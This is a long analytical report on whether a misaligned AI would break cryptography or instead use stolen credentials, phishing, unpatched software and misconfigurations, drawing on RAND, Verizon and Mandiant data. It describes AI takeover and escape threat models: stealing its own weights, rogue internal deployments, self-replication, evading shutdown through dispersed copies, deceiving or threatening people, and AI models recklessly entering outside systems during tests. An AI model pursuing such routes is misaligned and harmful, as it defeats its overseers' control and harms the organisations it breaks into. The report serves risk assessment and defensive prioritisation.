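# Would a misaligned AI need to break cryptography, or only exploit people and misconfigurations?

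## How intruders get into computer systems, and what breaking cryptography means

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry about misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue ends, or use means, that their developers and operators did not intend. To do serious harm, a misaligned AI would usually have to reach computers it has no permission to use. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and shows who produced it, protects nearly all of those computers. The AI might have to break the cryptography, or it could enter as human intruders do, by using stolen passwords, deceiving employees, or exploiting outdated software and incorrect settings.

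The answer matters because defenders have limited money and staff. If the mathematics is the likely point of failure, they should hurry to replace old ciphers and signature schemes, and governments should think hard about who may use AI to search for attacks on them. If intruders are more likely to exploit people and settings, the same effort does more good in login systems, updates and permissions. AI agents did get into real companies' systems in 2026, and Ross McKerchar argued afterwards, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. (McKerchar works for Sophos, which sells such protection.) But in the National Academies' *Cryptography and the Intelligence Community* (2022), an expert committee warned that a better attack on public-key encryption could affect widely used algorithms, and that somebody might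 exploit it in secret with little or no notice, so defenders who wait for evidence of a break may act too late.

Whether a misaligned AI needs to break cryptography and whether it could are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A thousand break-ins with stolen passwords would be evidence that it doesn't need to, but not that it couldn't. An intruder can also get in without breaking cryptography or relying on human error, by being the first to find a flaw in the software.

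### An ordinary intrusion

Suppose an insurance company's claims archive holds the medical records of half a million people. The company has encrypted the archive and every connection to it with sound modern methods. An intruder phones the help desk, poses as a claims adjuster who is locked out and facing a deadline, and persuades the clerk to reset the adjuster's password. The intruder uses the new password to read the adjuster's email and finds the login for an internal server in an old message. That server runs a program with a flaw that its maker fixed eight months ago, but nobody at the company has installed the fix. The intruder uses the flaw to take control of the server and finds a token there, a long string of characters that the nightly backup program uses instead of a password to access the archive. When the intruder presents the token, the archive accepts it, decrypts the records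 and sends them over an encrypted connection.

The encryption worked from beginning to end. It kept eavesdroppers out while the intruder copied half a million files.

The adjuster's mailbox was the intruder's *foothold*, the initial access an intruder uses to seek more. The password and the token are both *credentials*, meaning anything that proves identity to a system. The intruder's progress from mailbox to server to archive is an example of *lateral movement*, which means going from the first system to others connected to it. This intruder wanted the records, but another might want money or control of the machines.

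MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods. It has eleven main entries for gaining initial access to a system, and none of them is breaking a cipher. The catalogue describes what people have seen intruders do, so the omission is significant evidence about past intrusions.

The simplest way to get in is to log in with someone else's credentials. MITRE classifies this as "valid accounts" and includes the default logins that manufacturers build into their products. An intruder with a working login may not need malicious software, which makes the intrusion harder to detect.

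*Social engineering* means getting access by deceiving or pressuring a person. *Phishing* does this by message and *voice phishing* by phone, as in the call to the help desk. Social engineering is often how intruders get credentials.

Other routes go through the software. A *known vulnerability* is a published flaw, usually with a fix that some owners have not installed. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the maker does not know about when an intruder first exploits it. The maker has had zero days to repair it, so even a diligent owner has no update to install. A *misconfiguration* is a setting that leaves sound software open to intruders, such as one that allows access to a database without a login or creates an unintended path through the network. MITRE puts software bugs and misconfigurations in one entry, on attacks against internet-facing systems, but the distinction matters because an update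 does not fix a bad setting. Misconfigurations are especially important in AI testing, where developers run models inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that should keep a program from reaching anything outside it. A single forgotten network connection can break that isolation.

*Insider access* is access that a person or program already holds legitimately and then misuses. An AI agent with its own login to a company's email and code is inside those systems from its first day. Intruders can also reach a target indirectly, by tampering with a product before the customer receives it or by entering through a supplier the target trusts, but they still need one of the routes above to reach the supplier.

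### What encryption, signatures and hashes guarantee

Encryption scrambles data so that it reveals nothing useful to anyone without the key. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The most common symmetric method is AES, which the US standards agency NIST selected after a public competition. Public-key encryption uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, and knowing the encryption key does not help anyone decrypt. A person can therefore publish the encryption key and keep the decryption key private, so that strangers can send messages only that person can read. Public-key methods are slow, so computers mostly use them to agree on a symmetric key, then use that key to encrypt the data.

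A digital signature also uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private *signing key*, and anyone can check the signature with the public verification key. According to NIST, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has changed it since. Computers rely on signatures when they install software updates, so an intruder who steals a software maker's signing key can sign malicious updates that customers' machines will accept. Websites also rely on signatures, in the form of certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular name.

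A hash function reduces data of any length to a short digest, and finding a second input with the same digest would take an impractical amount of computing. Signature schemes usually sign the digest instead of the whole message. Many systems also store digests of passwords instead of the passwords themselves, so a thief who copies the list must still work out what they are.

Cryptographers measure the strength of a system in *bits of security*, where n bits means that breaking it takes about 2ⁿ operations. The usual recommendation is at least 128 bits. According to the National Academies, an attacker with a billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need 10.8 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

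That number describes guessing, but cryptanalysts look for faster methods. The security of RSA, a public-key system from 1977, depends on multiplying two large primes being easy while recovering them from the product seems to be hard. In 2022, the best known attack on a 2,048-bit RSA key would have taken about as much computation as guessing a 112-bit symmetric key. A faster attack would immediately weaken every such key. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in mathematics. Confidence comes from years of failed attempts by capable people to find shortcuts, plus a wide safety margin.

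One shortcut is already known in theory. A large enough quantum computer could efficiently factor the numbers RSA relies on and break the other public-key systems that were common in 2022. This threat is the reason for *post-quantum cryptography*, a set of newer public-key schemes that run on ordinary computers and rest on different mathematical problems. Symmetric ciphers are much less vulnerable, since a quantum search at most halves their bits of security and a longer key makes up the loss. The security of the newer public-key schemes is less well tested, because fewer people have tried to break them, and for fewer years.

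### Four ways the protection fails

Suppose the insurance company tightens its rules, and the archive now releases records only when a request carries the chief archivist's digital signature. An intruder can still get the records in four different ways.

The intruder might break the cryptography itself by finding a mathematical shortcut that recovers the archivist's signing key from the public verification key. This attack works even if nobody at the company has made a mistake, and every other organisation that uses the same scheme is open to it.

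The mathematics might be sound but the implementation flawed. In this case, the intruder sends an extremely long signature, which overruns the memory that the checking program reserved for it, and the archive ends up running the intruder's instructions. Such bugs have little to do with cryptography, even when they occur in cryptographic software. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) examined recorded vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption and signatures. They classed 27.2% as cryptographic and 37.2% as memory-handling errors.

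The check might also be missing or misapplied. For example, the archive's programmers might use a flawless library to confirm that each signature is valid but forget to confirm that it is the archivist's. An intruder could then make a new pair of keys, sign the request with them and get in. *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, an older study by Lazar, Chen and colleagues, examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities that a public database recorded between January 2011 and May 2014. It found that 83% were in applications that misused cryptographic libraries. The other 17% were in the libraries themselves and often had devastating consequences. Both studies counted flaws rather than break-ins, so a flaw that nobody exploits counts as much as one that thousands of people exploit.

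Finally, the intruder might steal the key by copying it from the archivist's laptop. The archive would then run every check correctly and hand over the records, because a signature proves only that someone had the signing key, not that it was the archivist. This theft would not appear in either study, because it can happen without any fault in the software.

This report uses *cryptanalysis* to mean only getting past a cipher or signature scheme by mathematics, without the key. NIST has a definition close to this one and also a wider one, which includes the search for errors in an implementation. The narrower definition suits this question better because a programmer's error and a mathematical discovery call for very different repairs. The company can fix its archive with an update, but replacing a broken scheme everywhere takes years, partly because systems go on supporting the old one so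 that older equipment keeps working.

### Shamir's maxim

Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of RSA, gave security people a maxim they still repeat: "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." It is the third of three "laws of security" on a slide reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004). The first two are that no system is perfectly safe and that halving the risk requires doubling the spending. The slide comes from "Cryptology: A Status Report", the lecture Shamir gave after the three inventors shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Shamir gave it in San Diego on 8 June 2003, according to John White's *2002 Turing Award Lecture Available Online* (2003).

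According to Kabay (2004), in *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography*, Shamir knew of no major security failure in which hackers had got in by heavy-duty cryptanalysis. Shamir also cited United States wiretaps from 2002. No federal wiretap encountered encryption, and the 16 that did among roughly 1,300 state and local cases still gave investigators the evidence they needed. The wiretap figures are thin support, because they mostly show that few targets were encrypting anything in 2002. In the same lecture, Shamir predicted successful attacks on some public-key schemes and key sizes within a few years, so the maxim needs the word "typically". Twelve years later, Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’* reported from the RSA Conference that Shamir had restated the principles and was unsurprised that they still held.

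The best explanation of why they might hold predates the lecture. In *Cryptography, Security and the Future* (Schneier on Security, 1997), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued that strong cryptography withstands attack until it is easier to get the information some other way. Encryption can't stop an attacker from getting one person's information by going through their rubbish, but it does stop the attacker from collecting a whole country's information, because nobody can search that much rubbish.

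On this account, the maxim holds because bypassing cryptography takes less effort than breaking it, and AI could make both easier. Easier cryptanalysis would make breaking cryptography more attractive, while easier deception and bug-hunting would make bypassing it more attractive. An AI that runs as thousands of copies might also search a great deal of discarded material. An intrusion would count against the maxim if somebody solved a hard cryptanalytic problem because no easier method would work.

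### Two kinds of misaligned AI

The difficulty of breaking in also depends on the kind of AI doing it. Most people picture one with aims of its own. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, uses "misaligned" for systems with "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society". *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a range from ordinary errors, such as false answers, to durable malign aims. It notes that studies have not demonstrated such aims in any deployed frontier model.

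An AI that has no aim beyond its assigned task, but does harm while completing it, is nearer the middle of that range. Anthropic reached this conclusion about its own Claude models in September 2026, after they had entered outside systems during security tests. It found recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and no evidence of goals beyond the task. Anthropic was judging its own products, but the finding is unflattering. For the company whose systems were entered, it is still a break-in, whatever the motive.

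Whether an AI is reckless or has aims of its own probably affects how it breaks in. A reckless AI will tend to use whatever weakness is closest to its task, which will seldom be a cipher unless the task is cryptanalysis. An AI with its own aims might have months to work and a strong reason to stay hidden, so a secret method of forging digital signatures would be worth more to it. A valid password would also be worth more to it, because an intruder who logs in with one looks much like the employee it belongs to.

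## What a misaligned AI would need access to

Threat models, step-by-step accounts of how an attacker could do harm, mostly describe a misaligned AI as seeking the same things: machines to run on, money, a copy of itself, protection from shutdown, and people who will help it. They differ on how capable it would have to be.

The most demanding standard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world, and counted an ability as one only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, an AI would use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control. It would use social manipulation to escape, win support and influence what people do. An AI with both superpowers could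 use almost any method, so the list is more useful for identifying what an AI would try to achieve than for predicting how.

In the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that roughly human abilities would be enough, because there could be so many copies. Karnofsky's estimate starts from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. If training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. The inputs are very rough, but the conclusion holds even if they contain large errors. The argument also avoids the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection to Bostrom, that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power, because it relies on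 the number of AIs instead.

The central claim of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control", in the words of AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In the book's story, an AI called Sable begins by stealing its own weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. According to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable then gets the use of 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted capacity in other people's server farms. The vagueness is reasonable because the story works with any of these methods, but it means we can't learn from the story which one a real AI would find easiest.

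### What stands in the way

Each of these aims has its own defenses to get past, and most of those defenses include cryptography. But the easiest way past them is usually to attack something other than the cryptography.

| What the AI seeks | What guards it | Cheapest way past the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud providers' login and billing systems | Rent it as a customer, or use someone else's login |
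| Money | Bank and exchange logins; for cryptocurrency, the owner's signing key | Earn it, or deceive the account holder |
| A copy of its own weights | The developer's permissions, encryption of stored files, monitoring of large transfers | Misuse access it already has, or find a less protected copy |
| Persistence | The operators' ability to find it and switch it off | Run copies in several places under other people's names |
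| Influence over people | Their judgement and their employers' checks | Persuade, pay, deceive or threaten them |

A misaligned AI could rent computing power. As Cold Takes points out, customers generally don't have to turn up in person to rent a server, so the AI could pose as a customer or have a human ally sign the contract. It could also steal computing power. The fullest catalogue of the methods is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American policy research organisation RAND of how to stop people stealing models. RAND interviewed 32 experts and collected hundreds of real cases. In one, hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, had left the control panels for their servers open to the internet with no password.

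Cryptocurrency is the form of money that depends most directly on cryptography, because whoever can sign with the owner's key can spend the coins. An AI that could forge those signatures could steal all the money it needed, but human thieves have stolen large sums without forging them. RAND cites a criminal ring that took $400 million in cryptocurrency from 50 Americans by SIM swapping, which means getting a phone company to move the victim's number to the thief's phone.

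The weights are harder to get. Encryption protects the stored file, but ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so a program with enough access to the running machine can read them. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, would reduce that risk, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production use. Forgotten copies may also exist, such as files left over from training or one that a researcher meant to delete. RAND's experts also worried about "break glass" access, the emergency powers held by a few people in IT operations or the legal department, sometimes over every encryption key in the company.

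The size of Sable's weight file may protect it better than encryption does. The file is eight terabytes, which would take about 18 hours to copy at a gigabit a second. That gives a monitoring team time to notice and stop it, provided somebody is watching and has the authority to cut the connection.

### Starting inside and starting outside

An AI running on its developer's network begins with insider access, and staff expect to see it at work. Encryption is seldom an obstacle, because the systems it uses decrypt data for it, as they would for any employee. Its main constraints are its limited permissions and the chance that someone will notice what it does.

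METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied this starting point with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether the companies' internal agents could begin a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. The companies could redact private information or quietly drop out, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor very relevant. If these terms distorted the result, they probably led the report to understate the risk. METR also expected robustness to increase substantially within months, so the finding that it was limited may already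 be out of date.

A copy running outside the developer's systems has lost its logins and its trusted position among staff, but nobody at the developer is monitoring it and it can choose its victims. Cold Takes describes a case in which cautious people run few AIs, leaving most of the world's computers free. A single AI could then hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and start earning money to rent more servers. Removing the copies might be harder than preventing them. In the fictional *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, there are so many copies that governments would have to shut down most data centres to eliminate them all, which the economy could not withstand. In real tests, reported by Landymore for Futurism, the Berkeley safety group Palisade Research found that models could copy themselves onto other machines without human help.

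For an AI that wants to leave with its own weights, the difficult step is getting them out of the one company that holds them, which knows how valuable they are. Once outside, the AI can get money, computing power and helpers from almost anyone.

### How hard the experts thought each route was

RAND graded attackers by their resources and asked its experts how likely each grade was to succeed by each route. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20% for a single operation, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily reaching them. The assumed victim is an average technology company with basic security. These are six of the 38 routes:

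| Route | Amateur, days, $1,000 | Skilled individual, weeks, $10,000 | Crime syndicate ($1 million) or insider | Leading state agency, $10 million | Top-priority state operation, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Known vulnerability with a fix available | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
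| Misconfiguration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defeating encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

So an amateur with a few days has roughly the same chance of deceiving an employee as a billion-dollar state operation has of defeating the encryption or authentication. Even this overstates the chance of success through cryptanalysis, because the bottom row also covers attackers who take over the system that issues credentials and then make their own. RAND expected only a few capable states to break the foundational encryption schemes themselves.

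Misconfiguration gets the same score as encryption for the two strongest attackers, probably because money can't make a victim misconfigure its servers. An attacker with only one target therefore depends on that target having made a mistake.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion from 2024, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. The scale also fits an AI badly, because RAND's grades combine staff, time, money, infrastructure and access, which tend to go together in human organisations. A runaway AI might have the working hours of a thousand experts but only an amateur's budget, no human agents to enter a building, and no government to protect it.

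### Any target or one target

A score for a single operation understates what an attacker can do by trying many times, as RAND notes. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each target has a probability p of being open, meaning that some cheap route into it works. The chance that a given target is closed is 1 − p. If the targets are independent, the chance that all n of them are closed is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is open is

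1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 0.001, so 999 of every 1,000 owners have left no such opening. An AI that tries 20 targets has about a 2% chance of getting into at least one. With 693 targets, the chance is about 50%. With 9,000 targets, about as many as an AI agent scanned in one real case, the chance is about 99.99%, and an average of nine would be open.

The 20 targets might be the internet-facing systems of one well-defended company, the only one that has what the AI wants. Better security protects that company far more than it hinders an AI that can use any victim. If every system became ten times less likely to be breached, the chance of getting into the company would fall from 2% to 0.2%, but an AI with 9,000 targets would still have a 59% chance of getting into at least one.

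The company can also add more barriers behind the first. RAND recommends two independent layers of security against crime syndicates and insiders, four against leading state agencies and eight against top-priority state operations. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting through each layer, two layers would cut the overall chance to 1% and four to one in 10,000. AI developers' progress towards this is uncertain. In *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website about protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker guessed that most leading labs were just finishing RAND's second security level and moving towards the third, which is the first to cover insiders.

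All these figures assume that each target is open or closed independently of the others. In reality, thousands of companies run the same software, so a flaw in it opens all of them at once. Suppose the 9,000 targets fall into 90 groups of 100, and everyone in a group uses the same product and is open or closed together. The average number of open targets is still nine, but the chance of finding any is now 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or 8.6%. On most days the AI finds nothing, but when it does find an open target, it finds at least a hundred. In 2017, attackers broke into nearly 23,000 MongoDB databases that had no password.

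Shared flaws are less of a setback for an AI that can wait, because each new flaw gives it another chance. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encrypted connections, and at least 186 vulnerabilities from 2022 alone that attackers had exploited. But shared flaws can also hurt a company with several layers of defense, because layers that share a component may fail together.

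Two other assumptions favour the AI too much. The first is that every open target is useful. Getting into a dentist's appointment system doesn't provide 2,000 GPUs, so n should count only the targets that hold something the AI needs. The second is that attempts carry no risk of exposure. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of exposing the AI, then by the same formula 9,000 attempts will almost certainly expose it. That risk matters to an AI that is trying to stay hidden, though it may not matter to a reckless one. However, servers receive so many automated probes that noticing one is much easier than tracing it to a runaway AI.

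### Whether human costs are a good guide

The case so far rests on the assumption that breaking cryptography is harder than the alternatives. The evidence for that comes from human attackers, nearly all of whom can make a phone call but very few of whom can do original cryptanalysis. *Superintelligence 8* notes that AIs "might have very different skill profiles", and an AI could well be brilliant at number theory and unconvincing on the phone. If so, the difficulty estimates in RAND's table are wrong for such an attacker.

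Cryptanalysis also has advantages that don't depend on how many resources it takes. Much of the work needs only public information, such as a scheme's specification and someone's verification key, so an AI could do it without accessing the victim's computers or creating a witness, as a phone call would. Most of the effort also comes before the first use. RAND estimated that an attacker who already had a break could easily use it 10,000 times a year, though each use would add to the risk of discovery. An AI could pass the method to all its copies.

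But an AI choosing the easiest route would choose cryptanalysis only if it were easier than every other route, not just easier than talking to people. Most of the others involve no conversation: looking for flaws in code, trying leaked passwords, checking for servers with no login. A system good enough at mathematics to make ciphers easier to break will probably also be good at reading code, which would make zero-days easier to find. It can also buy what it can't do itself. RAND found a phishing service that gets round multifactor authentication, the extra check after a password, for $400 a month, and zero-days on sale for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An AI that is bad at talking to people by phone could hire someone to make the calls.

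The argument that an AI may find different attacks easier than human attackers do is strongest for a single hardened system whose owner has installed the updates, trained the staff and limited the permissions. Forging signatures might be the easiest way left into such a system. An AI that would accept any victim would have reason to use cryptanalysis only if it became easier than scanning for a server with no password, which takes almost no effort.

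## What breach statistics show about how attackers get in

Breach statistics count what attackers did, whereas RAND's scores were expert opinion about what they could do. In the two best-known annual collections, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw, which accounted for just under a third of intrusions. Deceiving people and using stolen credentials together accounted for another quarter to a third. Neither report lists cryptanalysis among the main causes.

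### How the two reports count

Verizon, an American telecoms company, gathers anonymised cases from almost 100 contributors, such as forensics firms, police forces and insurers, and adds publicly known cases. The 2026 edition of its breach report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone with no right to it. It would class an intrusion that only used a company's processors as an "incident", so the breach count would exclude it, even though computing power is one of the first things a runaway AI would want. Verizon's figures on how attackers got in cover about 20,000 of the breaches, because they also leave out those that came from mistakes or from insiders misusing their access.

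Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, reports on its investigations in 2025, which took more than 500,000 hours. It counts intrusions whether or not the intruder took data, and it found evidence of data theft in 40% of cases. Its percentages are consistent with a total of about 410 investigations. This sample is much smaller than Verizon's, but one firm examined every case.

| First access | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud | Mandiant, ransomware |
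|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% | 27% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% | 10% |
| Phishing by message | 16% | 6% | 15% | – |
| Voice phishing or similar live deception | 6% | 11% | 23% | – |
| Access gained earlier by another group | – | 10% | – | 30% |
| Malicious or hijacked website | – | 8% | – | 10% |
| Insider | left out | 6% | 14% | – |
| Break-in at a supplier | – | 5% | 17% | – |
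| Password guessing | – | – | – | 20% |

A dash means there is no separate figure. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Verizon's 31% is up from 20% a year earlier. Part of the rise may come from Verizon collecting more cases in bulk for this edition from public extortion and espionage campaigns. A campaign that exploits one software flaw can add many victims at once. The change looks less abrupt in Mandiant's figures, where exploited flaws have led the list for six years in a row.

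Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon added a category for pretexting, which means drawing someone into a live exchange under a false story, often by phone. Without the new category, the figure would have been 16%, so reclassification accounts for three of the nine percentage points.

The insurance company's breach began with a call to the help desk. It might have counted as credential abuse under the old categories, but now it would probably count as pretexting. Mandiant would call it voice phishing. Neither report's first-access figures would include the outdated program on the internal server or the backup program's token, because the intruder used them after getting in.

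When every step of a breach is counted, not just the first, credential abuse moves back ahead of exploited software flaws. Verizon found it in 39% of breaches. It also found that people had unintentionally contributed to 62% of breaches by falling for a deception or making a mistake. So software flaws are the most common way in, but an intruder who starts with one will often go on to use somebody's login.

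### Why the figures differ so much by target

The ranking of entry methods in Mandiant's cloud cases is almost the reverse of the overall list. Voice phishing began 23% of the cloud cases, and exploited flaws began only 6%. This is probably because a cloud provider maintains much of the software, while the customer decides who may log in and what they may do, so an attacker who can't find an unpatched server can still phone an employee. SecurityWeek attributes the voice-phishing figure largely to two groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider.

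Insiders began 14% of the cloud intrusions. Across all of Mandiant's cases, most malicious insiders were North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false or stolen identities and send their pay to the regime. They went undetected for a median of 122 days. Their employers had issued working credentials to people they had met only online. A misaligned AI that could get through a remote interview might obtain access the same way, without having to steal credentials.

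How attackers get in also varies by type of victim. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), exploited flaws began 38% of breaches in manufacturing but only 22% in finance and insurance, where phishing was nearly as common at 20%. The differences between regions are even larger in Mandiant's data, where exploited flaws began 51% of cases in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 28% in the Americas. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, their share fell from 64% to 33% in a single year. Each region has so few cases that one large campaign can change its percentage substantially, and the overall 32% is not a fixed rate.

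Mandiant calculates its shares only from investigations in which it identified the first access. If investigators had failed to identify it in a third of cases, the 32% would fall to about 21% of all investigations. A separate Mandiant table of techniques suggests that the share of unidentified cases is substantial, since it lists voice phishing in 6.1% of investigations, compared with 11% of those with a known first access. The two counts may also use slightly different definitions.

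None of these figures shows much about how often misconfigurations let attackers in. VERIS's *Threat Actions*, which documents the coding scheme behind Verizon's data, classes misconfigurations as "error", and Verizon leaves breaches caused by error out of its first-access figures. Mandiant's "exploit" category covers only flaws listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities, and a database without a password would not be listed there.

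Insecure settings are common. Verizon reports that 37% of organisations in one dataset had a cloud administrator's account without multifactor authentication. In another dataset, of suppliers' cloud systems, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions remained unfixed after almost eight months.

### Credentials that intruders find along the way

Some intruders find the credentials they need after they get in. Mandiant recorded unsecured credentials, such as passwords in files and keys in program settings, in 10.4% of its 2025 investigations. In 1.0%, the intruder found private keys, which can be used without breaking any cryptography.

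Attackers can find credentials in code because programmers sometimes write a password or token into a program so that it can log in to another service. In one campaign that Mandiant investigated, attackers broke into a software supplier and stole the tokens that connected it to its customers. They used the tokens to enter the customers' systems, downloaded the customers' code and searched it for more credentials and keys. A single theft gave access to many organisations, each of which could provide credentials for others.

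Attackers also make such credentials public. Mandiant describes a malicious program called QUIETVAULT, which arrived through a tampered software package. It used any AI command-line tools on the victim's machine to search for configuration files, and copied any developers' tokens it found to a public code repository, where anyone who found them could use them.

### Known flaws stay open

Attackers can exploit known vulnerabilities because owners take weeks or months to install the fixes. Verizon measured this delay using a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. These are the flaws that owners have most reason to fix. Across more than 13,000 organisations, owners had completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws that scanners found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. They had fixed another 58% on some machines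 but not all, and had not fixed the remaining 16% at all. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11. In a larger set of scanning records, the number of cases, each a listed flaw on a particular system, grew from 69 million in 2022 to 527 million in 2025. Owners fixed more cases than before, but the total grew faster. Verizon also found that 60% to 70% of cases were still open after a week in every year it studied, and it suggests that this may be close to the limit of what current methods can achieve.

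Attackers keep exploiting old flaws for years. CISA's catalogue listed 1,526 flaws in February 2026, and attackers had exploited at least 991 of them during the previous 12 months. Verizon classed nearly half as under persistent attack, meaning that exploitation was visible on an average of 96% of days. About 80% of those became public before 2024.

Attackers also use zero-days. According to Mandiant, the three flaws it saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the company released a fix in April, and six more used it afterwards. At least two groups used the Microsoft flaw before the July fixes, and three more used it later. So a zero-day can attract more new attackers after it becomes a known vulnerability than it had while it was secret.

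SecurityWeek cites Google's count of 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, which is few enough to suggest that they are still scarce.

### Where cryptanalysis would appear

Verizon's classification scheme, VERIS, lists cryptanalysis as a form of hacking, alongside password guessing and denial-of-service attacks, so anyone entering a case with evidence of a broken cipher could record it. However, Verizon's main chart of how attackers first got in shows only selected categories. The four it reports add up to 66%, so at least a third of the breaches began in some other way, and a few of those could have involved cryptanalysis. Verizon would almost certainly have mentioned cryptanalysis if it were a frequent cause, but its absence from the chart is weaker evidence than a reported count of zero would be.

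Mandiant has no category for breaking a cipher. Such a case would have to go under "other", which makes up 13% and includes, for example, password guessing and tampered software. Its table of techniques follows MITRE's ATT&CK, which has no initial-access entry for breaking a cipher either.

The closest matches in that table are stolen or forged Kerberos tickets and authentication certificates. Kerberos tickets are electronic passes that Windows networks give to users who have logged in, and intruders stole or forged them in 2.7% of Mandiant's investigations. Most of those cases involved collecting encrypted tickets and guessing the password behind them, which works when the password is weak and doesn't require breaking the cipher. Authentication certificates were stolen or forged in 0.2% of investigations, or about one case.

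Signed malicious software was more common, at 8.3%. The same table shows attackers obtaining code-signing certificates in the same 8.3% of cases, so they seem to have used certificates acquired by ordinary means, such as theft or a false name, rather than forged signatures.

CISA's catalogue includes some cryptographic flaws. One was in DotNetNuke, a program for building websites, which used a weak encryption algorithm to protect the input it received. The flaw remained after an incomplete repair of an earlier one, according to GCVE's *Inadequate Encryption Strength*. This is mainly the third of the four ways cryptographic protection fails, misapplied cryptography, because the program used a weak cipher when strong ones were available. An attacker might still have to do some codebreaking to exploit the flaw, so misapplied cryptography and cryptanalysis can overlap, but the owner could fix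 the problem with an update.

One entry is not enough to tell what share of the catalogue's 1,526 entries concern cryptography. Even an exact share would be a poor guide to cryptanalysis, because the catalogue lists flaws in particular products and a secret attack on RSA itself would not change it.

CIRCL's *Cryptanalysis*, an entry in a public list of attack patterns, rates this kind of attack as low in likelihood and very high in typical severity. These ratings are judgements, but they fit the breach data reasonably well. Given the severity rating, a low share of past cases is not enough reason to ignore the problem.

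### Attacks that victims would not notice

Victims can report only the attacks they detect, and they would be unable to detect some cryptanalysis. An eavesdropper who recorded a company's encrypted traffic and decrypted it elsewhere would never log in, run a program on the company's machines or leave an entry in its logs. The company would have no reason to call Mandiant. If a rival later obtained the secrets, the company would probably suspect an employee.

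An attacker who used cryptanalysis to enter a system would leave traces, but investigators might misclassify them. Someone who forged a login token mathematically would look like a user with a valid token. Mandiant's category of stolen credentials typically includes cases in which the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with valid credentials. That rule is sensible when theft is by far the most likely explanation, but investigators who follow it would count a convincing forgery as a theft.

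Both datasets are biased towards attackers who reveal themselves. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's dataset, and its users want the victim to know about the attack. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, 44% of victims first heard of the intrusion from the attacker, and the median time to discovery was nine days. For espionage the median was 122 days, which counts only the intrusions that were eventually discovered. Intelligence agencies are the organisations most likely to have a secret cryptanalytic method, and their work is the least likely to appear in a breach report.

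A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that none of Mandiant's 410 or so investigations involved cryptanalysis. If a share p of such intrusions used it, and investigators always recognised it, the chance of seeing no cases would be

(1 − p)⁴¹⁰.

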